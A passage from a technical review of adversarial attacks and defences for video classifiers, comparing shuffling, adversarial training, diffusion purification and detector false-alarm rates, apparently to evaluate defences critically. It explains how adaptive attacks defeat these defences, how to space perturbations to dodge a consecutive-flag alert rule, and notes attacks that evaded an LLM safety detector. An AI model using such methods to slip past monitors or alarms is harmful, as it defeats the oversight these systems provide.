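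Plinskiy and colleagues tested the defences with adaptive attacks wherever they could compute or approximate a gradient through the defence. The table gives accuracy under four attacks, averaged over all models. I-FGSM repeats Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method many times, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. The Korhonen attack also adds noise, while StAdv slightly warps the picture.

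| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 67.0% |
| Shuffling frames | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% | 67.2% |
| Blurring | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% | 61.8% |
| Median over neighbouring frames | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 61.8% |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% | 71.4% |
| Rotating | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% | 63.5% |

Rotation was the best defence against I-FGSM, but it still left 86% of videos with wrong labels. The published rates imply that rotation also lowers accuracy on unaltered videos by about five percentage points. Several defences raised accuracy to 25–58% under the Korhonen attack but did almost nothing against I-FGSM. A paper that tested only the Korhonen attack could have presented them as useful.

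Shuffling shows the same problem more clearly. Hwang and colleagues found that randomly ordering the frames almost completely neutralized an ordinary many-step attack on I3D and SlowFast. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested shuffling on the Non-local network with 101 videos from UCF-101. With shuffling, the network's accuracy was 84.1% against an ordinary attack, 12.87% against an adaptive one, and 12.9% against TT, an attack that combines gradients from differently ordered copies of the video. TT does not require knowledge of the defence, because a perturbation that works in many frame orders also works after shuffling.

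Plinskiy and colleagues state that their benchmark cannot prove that a classifier is secure. The results may not apply to other kinds of video, and stronger or longer attacks could change the rankings. Some combinations of model, attack and defence may not work together. Plinskiy and colleagues have added support for UCF-101 and Something-Something V2, which would help test whether the results depend on scenes that can be identified from a single frame.

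### Training on attacked videos

Adversarial training makes the classifier itself harder to fool. At each training step, the software attacks the current version of the model and then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the attacked videos correctly. If θ stands for the weights, it looks for the θ that minimizes

average over training videos of [ maximum over p of J(x + p; θ) ]

Adversarial training adjusts the model to minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause. With a five-step gradient attack, each training update takes about six times as much computation, but the trained model takes no longer to label a clip.

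*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (Lo and Patel, 2020) measures the benefits and drawbacks of this approach on UCF-101. The table gives accuracy for a 3D convolutional network. The attacks add faint noise to the whole picture, or strong noise in a rectangle or along the border.

| Training | No attack | Whole picture | Rectangle | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered videos only | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
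| Whole-picture attack | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Rectangle attack | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% |
| MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% |

Training on faint noise raised accuracy under that attack from 3.3% to 49.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered videos by about ten percentage points. It gave almost no protection against the rectangle, a digital version of a printed patch. Training on the rectangle helped against the border, a similar attack, but much less against faint noise.

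MultiBN, Lo and Patel's method, trains on both faint noise and rectangles. It uses separate normalization layers for unaltered videos and each kind of attack, and a small second network estimates which layers suit the video. Its performance is more balanced, but it mislabels about one unaltered video in four. It labelled only 34.8% of videos correctly both without an attack and under every one of the study's four attacks.

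Lo and Patel also tried an adaptive attack that misled the second network, but it did less damage than the ordinary attack. Tramèr and colleagues regard such a result as a warning, since knowing about a defence should normally help an attacker. It is less worrying here because the ordinary attack already used gradients through the whole system. The attack also succeeded every time when the perturbation was unlimited, a check that the speech detector's evaluation had failed.

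*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as one of the few defences that hold up under adaptive tests, but notes that it becomes harder to use with larger models. A certified defence proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label, but that size is typically smaller than the changes an attacker can make without anyone noticing.

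### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before classification. VideoPure does this with a diffusion model trained on video. Its software works in four steps:

1. It compresses the video into a smaller representation and moves it six steps towards noise, which covers some of the perturbation. It adds the same noise to every frame to keep them consistent.
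2. The diffusion model removes the noise in steps and rebuilds the scene.
3. At each step, the software pushes the result away from the input, to remove more of the perturbation. It also uses optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent.
4. The classifier labels seven versions from different steps, and the most common label wins.

Jiang and colleagues tested VideoPure on about 100 videos from each of two datasets, using only videos that the classifiers had originally labelled correctly. Without a defence, the attacks reduced accuracy to between 4% and 12%. The table gives accuracy with VideoPure. "Approximate" and "accurate" describe how well the adaptive attacks estimated the gradient through the purifier.

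| Classifier and dataset | No attack | Ordinary attack | Adaptive, approximate | TT attack | Adaptive, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, UCF-101 | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 55.4% | 89.1% |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 98% | 75.2% | 90.1% | 68.3% | 63.4% |
| Non-local, Kinetics-400 | 91% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 61.0% | 81.0% |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 93% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 66.0% | 71.0% |

The approximate adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary attack in every row. On the Non-local network, accuracy was higher on attacked videos than on unmodified ones. Accuracy in the first row stayed at 100% when the perturbation limit rose from 4/255 to 16/255. These results suggest that the attack was following the wrong gradient, so they provide little evidence about VideoPure's strength.

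The approximation, called BPDA, treats the purified video as identical to the input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works fairly well for blurring or JPEG compression, which barely change the picture. Diffusion purifiers make larger changes even to unaltered inputs, so the approximation fails.

 

The lowest accuracy in each row is the better guide, and it ranges from 55.4% to 66.0%. That is far better than no defence, but well below the 90% to 100% under the approximate attack. Even these figures may be too high, because an attacker could choose the best attack for each video. Jiang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on 30 videos, and VideoPure kept 73.3% of them correctly labelled. One part of that attack took 10.3 hours per video. That is too slow to attack live footage directly, but it doesn't rule out preparing a universal perturbation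 in advance.

Newer attacks have defeated similar defences for images. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, which makes smooth changes resembling natural image content, reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%, while TARO's own purifier kept 90.10%. VideoPure would need to be tested against such smooth perturbations, especially since U3D's textures are also smooth.

VideoPure takes 8.5 seconds to process a 32-frame video on an RTX 3090 graphics card. At 30 frames per second, 32 frames cover 1.07 seconds, so one camera would need about eight cards to keep up, and every label would arrive at least 8.5 seconds late. Staff could accept that delay for a fall in a care home, but probably not for someone on a railway track.

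### A 1% false positive rate on live video

At 30 frames per second, a camera produces 162,000 non-overlapping 16-frame clips a day, half the number of overlapping clips considered earlier. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would raise 1,620 false alarms a day. To raise only one a day, it would need a rate of about 0.0006%.

Most alarms would be false even during an attack. If an attacker altered 100 clips in a day and the detector caught 80 of them, staff would receive about 1,700 alarms, and fewer than 5% of those would be real.

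Requiring several flags in a row reduces false alarms sharply if errors are independent. The table assumes a detector that catches 80% of attacked clips and an attack that lasts three clips, or 1.6 seconds.

| Flags in a row | False alarms a day | Chance of detecting the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,620 | 99% |
| 2 | 16 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 51% |

Requiring three flags in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every six days only if errors in neighbouring clips were independent, and they are not. A reflection or unusual posture that causes a false flag in one clip is usually still there half a second later. Suppose that after one false flag, the next clip has a 50% chance of another, while the overall rate remains 1%. The camera would then produce about 810 runs of false flags a day, and a quarter of them would last at least three clips. Staff would get about 200 false alarms a day,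 more than a thousand times the number in the table. Overlapping clips would make this worse because they share frames.

An attacker who knows that the detector alerts only after three flagged clips in a row can also work around that rule. Under the robbery rule described earlier, changing 11 of 30 outputs is enough to prevent an alarm. An attacker who also knows where the clips begin could space those changes so that no three attacked clips are consecutive. The detector could then flag all 11 and still not alert anyone. Counting flags over a longer window would fix this, but would bring back some of the false alarms.

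### Why AUC hides the problem

Two detectors can have the same AUC but perform very differently in use, because AUC covers every detection threshold, including ones that would flag half of all normal video.

Suppose detector A gives 80% of attacked clips a higher score than any normal clip, and scores the other 20% no differently from normal clips. Its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Detector B scores every attacked clip above 80% of normal clips, but cannot distinguish attacked clips from the remaining 20%. Its AUC is also 0.90. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches about 80% of attacks and B catches 5%.

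Real detectors show similar differences. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second image classifier to check the first and tested it with adaptive attacks. The AUC and detection rates are averages over three training runs.

| Images and attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, many small changes | 0.791 | 21.5% | 38.8% |
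| SVHN, many small changes | 0.808 | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| SVHN, limit on total change | 0.715 | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Between the last two rows, the AUC falls by about a tenth, but the detection rate at 1% false positives falls by more than nine tenths. Vashagh and Razavi-Far chose a threshold for actual use that flagged about 5% of normal images. At that threshold, 57% of the attacks in the first row got past the detector.

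AUC also measures a detector's performance on a fixed set of inputs, while an adaptive attacker keeps changing an input until the detector's score for it falls below the threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) makes this point about a detector for language models. In one test, the detector flagged none of the attacks, which succeeded on 94% to 98% of harmful requests.

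Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. Live video needs a much lower false positive rate, which is difficult to measure. VLAD's tests used at most 1,600 videos per classifier. Even a detector that raised no false flags on 1,600 normal clips could still have a false positive rate of almost 0.2%, or about 300 false alarms a day per camera. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a day, a developer would need about 486,000 independent normal clips with no false flags. One camera records that many clips in three days, but in practice more footage would be needed because neighbouring clips are too similar to count as independent.
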